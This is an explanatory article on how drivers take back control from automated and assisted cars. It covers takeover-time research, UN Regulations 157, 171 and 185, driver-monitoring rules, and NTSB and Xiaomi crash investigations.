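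After the experiment, 20% of participants at UCL and 4% at Loughborough said that no activities should be allowed. A complete ban could make drivers sleepy, since they would have nothing to do. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Miller and others in which 27% of people supervising an automated car showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read. Zhang and colleagues found that people whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take back control than alert people with no task, though few studies had tested this.

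### Hands return before understanding

A driver can take back the wheel before knowing what to do. In a 2013 experiment summarised by Liang and colleagues, Gold and others gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h either five or seven seconds to take over. The drivers made their first input after an average of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds respectively, so most had time left over, but they had low situation awareness even with seven seconds.

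Zeeb and others similarly found that drivers' previous activity had little effect on how soon they put their hands back on the wheel, but those who had been reading or watching videos strayed further from the centre of the lane afterwards.

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) studies how long people take to understand a traffic situation when they don't also have to control the car. Lu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology showed 34 people video clips of simulated traffic from the driver's seat, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed cars on a plan of the road to show where the other vehicles had been and how fast they were going compared with their own car.

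People reported the number of cars more accurately as the clips got longer, but stopped improving somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Judging relative speeds took 20 seconds or more, according to the Department for Transport's account of the experiment. At 110 km/h, a car covers 210 to 370 metres in 7 to 12 seconds. The driver with roadworks 300 metres ahead might have covered most of that distance before knowing how many cars were nearby.

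Drivers do not need a complete picture for every takeover. Someone who only has to brake behind a queue can ignore a van two lanes away. People can also grasp the gist of a scene within a second. Lu's participants had to remember the traffic after it had disappeared, which drivers do not have to do. The 7 to 12 seconds is better understood as the time people need to build a fairly full picture than as the minimum for a safe response.

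In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues showed 32 people clips in which the car ahead sometimes slowed to a standstill, and asked them to choose between doing nothing, braking, and swerving left or right. Even after watching a hazardous scene for nine seconds, they chose correctly only 75% of the time. When the clip lasted one second, the hazard ahead kept people from looking at the rear-view mirror, so they knew less about what was behind them. A driver who swerves after one glance may not know whether the next lane is free.

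These participants watched the traffic on a screen from the start. Real drivers would first have to look up and put things down, but they could also begin braking while they assessed the situation. The result suggests that nine seconds of looking does not guarantee a good decision, but because of these differences, it does not mean that a quarter of drivers would crash.

Drivers can take even longer to regain stable control. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) cites a 2014 simulator study by Merat and others in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation switched off, and up to 40 seconds to control the car stably. Hua and colleagues attribute these long times partly to drivers being unable to predict when the automation would disengage. A driver who expects a handoff at a particular motorway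 exit may regain stable control much sooner.

Drivers take over better if they start watching the road before they have to act. Lu and colleagues had 41 people try two systems in a simulator. The first asked the driver to watch the road when the car was 12 seconds from a zebra crossing. If pedestrians then stepped out, it issued a takeover request five seconds before the car would have hit them. The second issued only the takeover request. With the earlier alert, people took over better and reported a lower workload. Early alerts work for hazards that the car can anticipate, such as a crossing on its map, but not for a burst tyre.

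### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Short takeover times usually occur in emergencies. Zhang and colleagues point out that in several experiments, drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. A fast response in such cases may be a sign of danger, and a harsh swerve can itself cause a crash.

A slow takeover is just as hard to interpret. One driver may spend six seconds putting a phone away and checking the mirrors, while another may keep reading for most of that time before taking over. Their steering and braking records would look the same. To distinguish them, an investigator would need to know where each driver was looking and what they were holding, which usually requires footage from inside the car.

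Takeover time can also mislead the engineers who design takeover requests. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts that showed where the hazard was did not make people respond sooner on average. Such an alert might still help a driver steer the right way, but a study that measured only takeover time would not detect that benefit. For similar reasons, Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should give drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect hazards further ahead, rather than simply aim for a low average takeover time.

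### Models of the response

Some psychologists use evidence-accumulation models to describe when a driver responds. In these models, the driver picks up noisy evidence that they need to act, such as a stationary car growing larger in the windscreen, and brakes or steers once the evidence adds up to a threshold. In the simplest version, the mean decision time is *a*/*v*, where *a* is the threshold and *v* is the average rate of accumulation. The model adds a delay for sensing the alert and moving the limbs.

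If the threshold is 100 units and evidence arrives at 50 units per second, the decision takes two seconds on average. If the hazard is harder to see and evidence arrives at 25 units per second, it takes four. The standard deviation grows faster than the average. It is proportional to 1/*v*^1.5, so halving the rate *v* makes it about 2.8 times as large. This would help explain why Zhang and colleagues found more variation in conditions with slower averages, and why a few responses take far longer than the rest.

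The threshold, meaning how much evidence a driver needs before acting, can represent caution. A driver with plenty of time can wait for more evidence and make fewer mistakes, while one who expects a collision acts on less. The same driver may therefore respond faster but less accurately in one takeover than in another.

The simplest models predict when someone will act but not how well they will drive. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well people control the vehicle in the first seconds after a handoff. They trained a simulated driver with three human limitations: it misjudges distances, especially long ones; it treats objects that approach quickly as particularly threatening; and its actions lag behind its decisions. The model then continually adjusts its estimates of these limitations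 to match a real driver's steering and pedal inputs.

In a test with 41 people, this model detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that did not adapt to the driver. Sun and colleagues want cars to use such predictions to help people who have taken the wheel but are not yet driving safely. Such a car would still be sharing control after the point at which most studies stop timing the takeover.

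## How much warning a car must give, and what it does if nobody responds

A takeover request has to come early enough for the driver to take the controls, work out what is happening, and then brake or change lane. As an inequality:

time budget ≥ takeover time + time to understand + time for the manoeuvre

The middle term covers only the understanding that comes after the driver's first input, since people also take in some of the scene before they touch anything. If a driver turns the wheel 3.5 seconds after the chime, understands at 7 seconds which lane is closing, and takes another 4 seconds to change lanes, the car is clear of the closed lane 11 seconds after the chime. The roadworks were 10 seconds away when the chime sounded, so this driver, who was slower than average but hardly careless, still needs the car to slow down.

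### From seconds to metres

In ten seconds a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If nobody responds, it also needs room to stop. The table is based on a car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then slows at 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
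| 110 km/h | 306 m | 117 m | 423 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The car can easily provide these distances before a motorway exit, because the exit is on its map and it can issue the request half a kilometre early. For a hazard that is not on the map, the warning cannot start until the sensors recognise it. If they reliably recognise a row of cones at 200 metres, a car travelling at 60 km/h can drive on for almost ten seconds before it has to start braking. At 130 km/h it has to start after one second, because stopping takes 163 of the 200 metres.

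A manufacturer can therefore give more warning of unexpected hazards only by fitting longer-range sensors or having the car drive more slowly. The car can also give the driver more time by slowing down after asking the driver to take over. At 110 km/h, a car reaches roadworks 300 metres ahead in just under ten seconds, but if it slows to 80 km/h at 2 m/s², it takes nearly 13.

### How many drivers need more than ten seconds

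At one site in the UK simulator study, people who had been playing Tetris on a handheld phone needed an average of 4.58 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 3.18 seconds. Estimating how many would need more than ten seconds requires assuming a distribution for the times. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a reasonable choice because takeover times cannot be negative and have a long tail of slow responses.

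The variance of the logarithms is ln(1 + 3.18²/4.58²), or about 0.39, which gives a standard deviation of 0.63. Their mean is ln(4.58) minus half the variance, or about 1.33, for a median of 3.8 seconds. The logarithm of 10 is 2.30, about 1.56 standard deviations above the mean, and roughly 6% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The 99th percentile is about 16 seconds.

The choice of distribution matters most for the slowest drivers. A bell curve fitted to the same two figures would put about 4% of drivers above 10 seconds and the 99th percentile at 12 seconds, but it would also give some drivers a takeover time below zero. The drivers tested also don't represent the public, because they were expecting the request.

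Not all of the 6% would crash, because a car that gets no response should begin stopping on its own. But the calculation covers only the first term of the inequality. If drivers also need five seconds after their first input to understand the situation and act, a ten-second budget leaves five for the takeover, and about a third of these drivers would take longer than that.

### UN Regulation 157

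*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed handoff rules for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 they may drive at up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop. The manufacturer must base the top speed it declares on the sensors' forward detection range.

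The car monitors the person in the driver's seat throughout. If they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle the belt, it issues a transition demand, or takeover request. It must also check that they are available to drive, using at least two signs, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed two of these in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue the transition demand.

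Someone reading a book blinks and moves their head, so they pass the check. Under the longest intervals these rules allow, someone who nods off just after passing could sleep for 30 seconds before the warning begins, 15 seconds while it sounds, and at least ten more before the car starts to stop. At 110 km/h, the car would travel about 1.7 kilometres in that time. A manufacturer can set shorter intervals, and a camera that detects closed eyes should react sooner.

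The reason for a transition demand determines when the car must issue it. For a planned event, which is one known in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. An unplanned event is likely to happen at some point but is not known in advance. The United Nations text lists roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry as examples. The car issues a demand as soon as it detects one of these, however close it is. It also issues one immediately when it detects a fault that prevents it from meeting the rules.

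The car keeps driving during the transition. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless something such as an obstacle makes that necessary, or it is jolting the brakes at low speed to warn the driver. Films or games on the car's own screens switch off when the demand begins, but those on a phone in the driver's hand do not.

Accounts of the regulation disagree on whether the minimum warning is four seconds or ten. The text uses both figures, for different purposes:

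| Time after the transition demand begins | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A visual signal, plus a sound, a vibration or both |
| 4 seconds at the latest | A stronger warning, which must include something the driver can feel if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The car begins to stop itself if the driver has not taken over |

The car must strengthen its alert within four seconds. It must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond, and the paragraph sets no maximum wait.

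The car may have to start braking before even a ten-second warning is over. In the roadworks example, the car detects the cones at 300 metres, and at 110 km/h it would reach them before the ten seconds were up. The regulation separately requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane, so if it brakes at 4 m/s², it has to start about six seconds after the chime. The driver therefore has about six seconds at full speed and nearly eight more while the car slows down.

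### Taking back control under Regulation 157

A driver can end automated driving by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Braking without holding the wheel can slow the car, but the car keeps steering and issues a transition demand. This prevents a driver whose hands are off the wheel from switching off the automated steering just by braking.

During a transition demand, a driver can also take back control by holding the wheel, provided that the car confirms they are attentive. It may check that their eyes are mainly on the road, that they are looking at the mirrors, or that their head is turned towards the driving task. This should stop a few people from taking the wheel while still looking at a phone, but it cannot establish that the driver has understood what they see.

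Once the driver has taken over, the car may not automatically switch to a lower level of assistance that keeps steering or controlling speed. This prevents confusion about how much of the driving the car is still doing. Emergency braking and stability control stay on.

### If nobody responds

If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds and then begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre (more commonly, a minimal risk manoeuvre). It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². The regulation allows brief harder braking, for instance to rouse the driver with a jolt. The driver can still take over at any point until the car stops.

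After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once instead of waiting ten seconds, though it must still try to hand over safely. The United Nations definition of a severe vehicle failure includes a loss of power, failed brakes and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. So when a tyre bursts, the car need not wait for the driver to feel it and act, but the vehicle may be hard for either the driver or the computer to steer.

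The car makes an emergency manoeuvre when it could not avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². If a lorry sheds its load 40 metres ahead, the driver has no time to take over, so the car brakes as hard as necessary, or swerves if it can do so safely. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. Afterwards it carries on driving.

Regulation 157 does not rely on a person to handle hazards that leave only a second or two, which was Bainbridge's condition for automating a fast process. Hazards that leave perhaps five or six seconds are harder, because the driver may have time to interfere with the car's braking but not to understand why it is braking. The regulation governs only whether the car can be sold, and liability during the transition is a matter for national law.

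### The 2026 regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, approved broader rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules have two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and accept one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a second group, which includes the United States. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that members of this second group are expected to begin adopting all or part of the text, or tell WP.29 why they cannot.

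Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both texts use the term "fallback user" for the person who must take over when asked. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the negotiators' working papers, describes several of the provisions. The car must continuously give the user enough information to take over, for instance through ambient lighting or a change in dashboard colour. Before the car hands over control, the user must be "suitably engaged", which includes looking at the area relevant to driving. Negotiators proposed guidance that divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Under that guidance, looking at one of these may be enough in some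 situations, so the five people in the UK study who never looked at a mirror might all have met the standard.

If the handoff fails, the car falls back to a "mitigated risk condition", which is roughly where a minimal risk manoeuvre ends.

The new rules seem to leave more to the manufacturer than Regulation 157 does. A session report reproduced with WP.29's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* notes that they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, a "safety case" in which it argues that the system is safe, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. A company can therefore justify a warning time that suits its own car, whereas a single figure might be too short for one model and pointless for another. But the company also makes the first judgement about how slow a driver it has to allow for. One proposal for the guidance would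 have companies test people who resemble the expected users, not only engineers. That would help, provided they look at the slowest of those people as well as the average.

In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation, submitted amendments to tighten the handoff provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the car would have to strengthen its warnings if the user was slow to re-engage, and to switch off any film or game it provided. If there was too little time for a safe handoff, it would have to come to a stop instead of passing control to an unprepared user. Regulation 157 already contains versions of the requirements on warnings and entertainment.

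Another amendment would define when a handoff initiated by the car begins, which the existing text does not clearly do, according to the summary. The sponsors want to establish that an early notice to get ready does not start the handoff. Otherwise, a manufacturer could include the early notice in the time budget, and a driver who ignored it as optional would appear to have had more time to respond than they did. The amendments are still proposals. The group responsible for the next phase first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

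### Designing the alert

An alert has to reach people who are looking elsewhere, so a dashboard message alone is not enough. Sound and vibration both shorten the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' model, and vibration through the seat or wheel also reaches someone wearing headphones. Regulation 157 permits a request to start with only a light and a sound, as long as vibration follows within four seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 144 metres in that time.

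A stronger alarm gets attention but gives no information, and it may compete with whatever the driver is trying to work out, as the warnings in the cockpit of flight 447 did. The amendments that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would therefore have the warning subside once the user is re-engaging, if enough time remains. On the display, "Lane closed ahead" would take up little more space than the bare instruction in the UK study, and could save a driver time searching for the reason.

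A car can also split the alert in two, with a first signal to prepare and a second to act. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and others on how far apart the two signals should be. Drivers did well with a seven-second interval and were most satisfied with it. With nine seconds, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before the alert.

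### Adjusting the time to the driver

That result is one reason to doubt that a longer time budget is always better. Drivers who hear a request long before anything happens may take it for a false alarm and pay less attention to the next one. Most takeover experiments use a single fixed budget, commonly seven seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives its Level 3 drivers ten. A fixed budget is likely to be too short for some drivers and longer than others need.

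Liang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology looked for a way to set the warning time for each driver. They put 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a simulated car driving itself at 100 km/h. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead, it beeped three times and displayed a message asking the driver to take over. The driver then had to change lanes, pass the collision and move back. Each person did this nine times, with no, light or moderate traffic and three versions of a memory task.

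Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe. The memory task had less effect. The experiment was mainly about the takeover buffer, the time left after the driver's first deliberate input, which has to cover the last two terms of the inequality. Drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds braked most gently, were most satisfied and reported almost no worry about an accident. Results differed little between five seconds and six.

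But the budget was always seven seconds, so only drivers who took over within one or two seconds had a buffer of five or six. Those drivers may have done better because they were more skilled or alert, or had an easier version of the task, rather than because of the extra time. The evidence that a buffer longer than seven seconds does harm comes from the earlier studies, since nobody in this experiment had one.

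After each takeover, people reported how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and slower drivers wanted more than fast ones. The preferred budget fitted a straight line:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who takes two seconds to respond would want about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who takes five would want 10.4. The handheld phone users in the UK took 4.58 seconds on average, for which the line gives almost exactly 10.

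Liang and colleagues turned these preferences into a simple rule. The car predicts how long the driver will need to take over, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The rule matched people's stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, with a 13% smaller average error. Oddly, a driver expected to take 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while one expected to take 3.1 gets only 8.4. Nobody has driven with the rule yet, so whether it would prevent crashes is unknown.

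An adaptive budget also depends on a prediction of the driver's response time, which the car may underestimate. If the car expects three seconds and the driver takes eight, the rule leaves little more than one second for the manoeuvre. The rule also cannot provide more warning than the sensors allow. If a hazard first becomes visible at 200 metres, a car that predicts a slow response can only drive more slowly beforehand or brake earlier. Liang and colleagues therefore intend their method for non-urgent situations.

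### Stopping in a live lane

The time budget matters partly because a car often cannot stop safely by itself on a motorway. Regulation 157 allows a minimal risk manoeuvre to end on the hard shoulder or the verge, but also in the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in. The car must choose whichever minimises the risk, so it may stop in the middle lane if traffic alongside is heavy or a sensor has failed.

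Suppose a car has stopped in its lane, and a lorry hides it from a driver coming up behind at 130 km/h. The lorry swerves away 100 metres short of the car. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², they need about 147 metres to stop, so they will hit the car at more than 90 km/h. At 60 km/h the same driver would need only 45 metres, which is why stopping in lane was easier to defend when the rules confined these systems to slow traffic.

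The ability to change lanes, compulsory above 60 km/h, is meant to reduce this danger, but it doesn't help where there is no hard shoulder. The car may accept a tighter gap than it would for ordinary overtaking, particularly when moving towards the hard shoulder. It should still aim not to make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with a limit of 3.0 m/s² for a normal lane change. It generally has to wait three seconds after starting to slow before it changes lanes.

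Stopping is still usually better than continuing in conditions the car cannot handle with nobody able to drive. But regulators may not learn how often stops go wrong. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper submitted to the UN negotiators in April, points out that the new regulation neither defines a stop in an unsafe place nor requires manufacturers to report one. The negotiators have left until the next phase of their work the question of whether the choice of stopping place contributed to a later collision.

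A stop in a live lane also leads to another handoff. Under Regulation 157, the automated system switches off once the car is stationary, and the car won't move again without manual input. A driver who slept through the alarms may wake in the middle lane with the hazard lights flashing and have to decide, with no time budget, whether to drive off into fast traffic or get out.

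## Handoffs without warning: driver assistance and driver monitoring

Unlike a Level 3 car, a Level 2 car may reach its limits without warning the driver. It can follow a misleading lane marking or approach a stopped lorry without slowing, because its sensors and software have detected nothing unusual. The driver has to notice the failure as well as respond to it.

With no takeover request, the time budget starts when an attentive driver could first see the problem, and it has to cover an extra step:

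time the hazard is visible ≥ time to notice that the car is not responding + time to act + time to understand + time for the manoeuvre

Even a driver who is watching the road can be slow to notice that the car is not going to brake. A driver who sees brake lights ahead cannot tell at first whether the car is about to respond. Waiting a second or two to find out is reasonable if the car has braked every time before, but it uses up time the driver may need.

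Some silent failures follow from design decisions. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). Ford's reason is that at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind.

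That is a sensible reason, but the owner's manual does not mention the restriction. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly for dozens of moving queues would have little reason to suspect it.

### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. The clips come from 364 drivers and 99 car models, and each covers the ten seconds before and after the system disengaged. They excluded cases in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a traffic light, which left 6,206 takeovers.

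In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so the 65.6% partly reflects the short delay between the two. Still, it suggests that drivers, rather than cars, started most of these handoffs.

The study also measured time-to-collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of four seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time-to-collision in the five seconds after disengagement was below the lowest in the five seconds before.

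The cars were already getting closer, so this does not mean that taking over made matters worse. Even when the driver brakes, time-to-collision keeps falling unless the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. In the example, that threshold is 10²/40, or 2.5 m/s². When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. About a quarter of the closing conflicts lasted more than five seconds.

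Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 safety-critical events. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video, but the recorded sensor data omitted it, showed it late or did not match it. These cases are consistent with silent failures, although the recordings cannot show which component was at fault.

All the recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot only recorded while the car's factory system drove, and in the rest it was driving. People who install such software probably know more about its limits than the average owner. Because every clip contains a takeover, the clips show how well drivers recover after noticing a problem, but not how often they fail to notice one.

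### How driver monitoring works

Most Level 2 cars monitor the driver, because the driver is the main protection against silent failures and people watching a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. The older method measures the small twisting forces that hands apply to the steering wheel. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, a visual warning appears after 15 seconds without any such force.

A torque sensor detects only that something is pulling on the wheel, so a driver can satisfy it by hanging a weight from the wheel or by holding the wheel while reading a phone. Drivers may also ignore the warnings. Before a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the car's Level 2 system was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

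A driver-facing camera gives more direct evidence. On the Ford Mustang Mach-E it sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen, and only the windscreen counts as attention to the road. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to 10 km/h or a complete stop. Some systems also have a lockout, which disables them for the rest of the trip if the driver repeatedly fails to respond.

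In the 2022 Mach-E, looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look at the road for 0.2 seconds in every five, or 4% of the time, without getting an alert.

### The San Antonio crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. It hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was doing 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. The driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

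| Time before impact | Where the driver was looking | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 seconds | Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 seconds | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 seconds | Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 seconds | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 to 0.2 seconds | Central screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 seconds to impact | Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, in three glances too brief for him to identify a dark shape as a stopped car. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Each glance restarted the monitoring system's timer, so he got no alert in those five seconds, and the system classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

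The car alerted the driver to look at the road twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he did so both times. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That estimate appears to include all of a glance that began before the 30-second period, so the true total could be as low as 10 seconds. Either way, the alerts got him to look at the road only briefly.

An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the Honda. A woman driving ahead of the Ford avoided it by quickly changing lanes, and she estimated that the collision happened 5 to 15 seconds later. But she called it a narrow escape and did not remember seeing any lights on the Honda, although police found its hazard lights flashing after the collision.

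### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had apparently broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both men died. The Mach-E was doing 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). Pennsylvania later prosecuted its driver, who had been drinking.

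According to the car's records, she looked at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a picture from the driver-facing camera two seconds before impact shows her hand around a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it does not capture what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

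The car's forward sensors did no better than its driver. They registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres. The confidence of that detection was zero on a scale of zero to five, and automatic emergency braking required a five. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react.

Speed made all this worse. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 123 metres to stop from 72 mph, but only 59 from 45 mph. Ford offers a cruise control feature that reads speed-limit signs, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. Even when the feature is on, they can set the speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

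### Probable causes and Ford's response

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers. In San Antonio, it found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond while distracted, likely by the navigation display, and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position also contributed. The Honda's driver may have stopped there because he was impaired, as his alcohol level was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

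In Philadelphia, the NTSB found that the probable cause was impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction, likely from a phone. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors. The NTSB criticises the driver monitoring at length in its report but does not mention it in either statement of probable cause. These findings concern safety and do not determine legal liability.

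Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems based on radar and cameras to respond to a stationary vehicle when approaching it at high speed at night. Since nothing else in the car could be relied on to prevent the crash, this strengthens both the case against a driver who stops watching and the case for better driver monitoring.

In a letter to Ford's chief executive on 14 April, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the company's new cars warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or at the road behind it, and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. The NTSB asked for a reply within 90 days but cannot compel Ford to make the changes.

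Investigators were lucky to have the gaze record. No US rule requires a car to record what its Level 2 system was doing, and in San Antonio the main BlueCruise module saved no data about the crash. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum.

### An alert seconds before impact

Even when a Level 2 car does detect a hazard, the alert may come too late. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, China, killing the three students inside. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic onto the other. Xiaomi published this timeline three days later:

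| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver-assistance system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car issues a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree right of centre and the brake pedal is at 38% |
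| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last confirmed speed is about 97 km/h |

The driver had two to four seconds between the warning and the impact and took over in about one second, which is fast by the measure most simulator studies use.

It is unclear whether anyone could have stopped in time. Braking at 7 m/s² from 116 km/h takes about 74 metres, and the car would cover another 32 metres in the second before the driver acted. The speeds and times in the log put the barrier roughly 60 to 120 metres away when the warning came. Full braking might have stopped the car in time from 120 metres, but not from 60. The driver pressed the pedal less than halfway while also steering, which is understandable for someone who had just learned of the obstacle.

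The log came from the company whose system was in use, and its times are rounded to the second. It does not show where the driver was looking when the warning came. A driver watching the road might have seen the roadworks well before the car responded to them.

### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets rules for Level 2 systems in countries that apply it. It states that "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". Manufacturers must still design the system so that a driver can safely intervene at any time, allowing for the driver's reaction time.

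The regulation accepts that silent failures will happen. A manufacturer has to list the limits its system cannot detect, and persuade the approval authority that each one does not make the system unsafe. The car must monitor both hands and eyes. Under the original text, it has to respond to a driver who keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h no later than these times:

| Time after the driver looks away | What the car must do |
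|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Strengthen the request, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take the controls immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 110 km/h, a car travels 550 metres in 18 seconds. A separate sequence for hands begins with a request after five seconds without a hand on the wheel, or up to ten if the driver is watching the road. If the car more than once begins stopping itself because the driver is inattentive, the system must lock the driver out until the car is next started.

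Under Regulation 171, a glance must last at least 200 milliseconds to count as renewed attention, the same minimum as in the Mach-E. Unlike Ford's system, a system approved under the regulation must have a way to handle repeated short glances away, such as requiring a longer look at the road before the timer restarts. The text leaves the details to the manufacturer. According to the text, monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

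### Safety ratings for driver monitoring

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has more specific requirements. A system must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30. Only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. The system must also detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel, where the Philadelphia driver seems to have held hers. The San Antonio driver's glances at the road would have been too short to restart the count, but if he looked away for only ten of the last 30 seconds, the warning about accumulated glances might have come just before impact.

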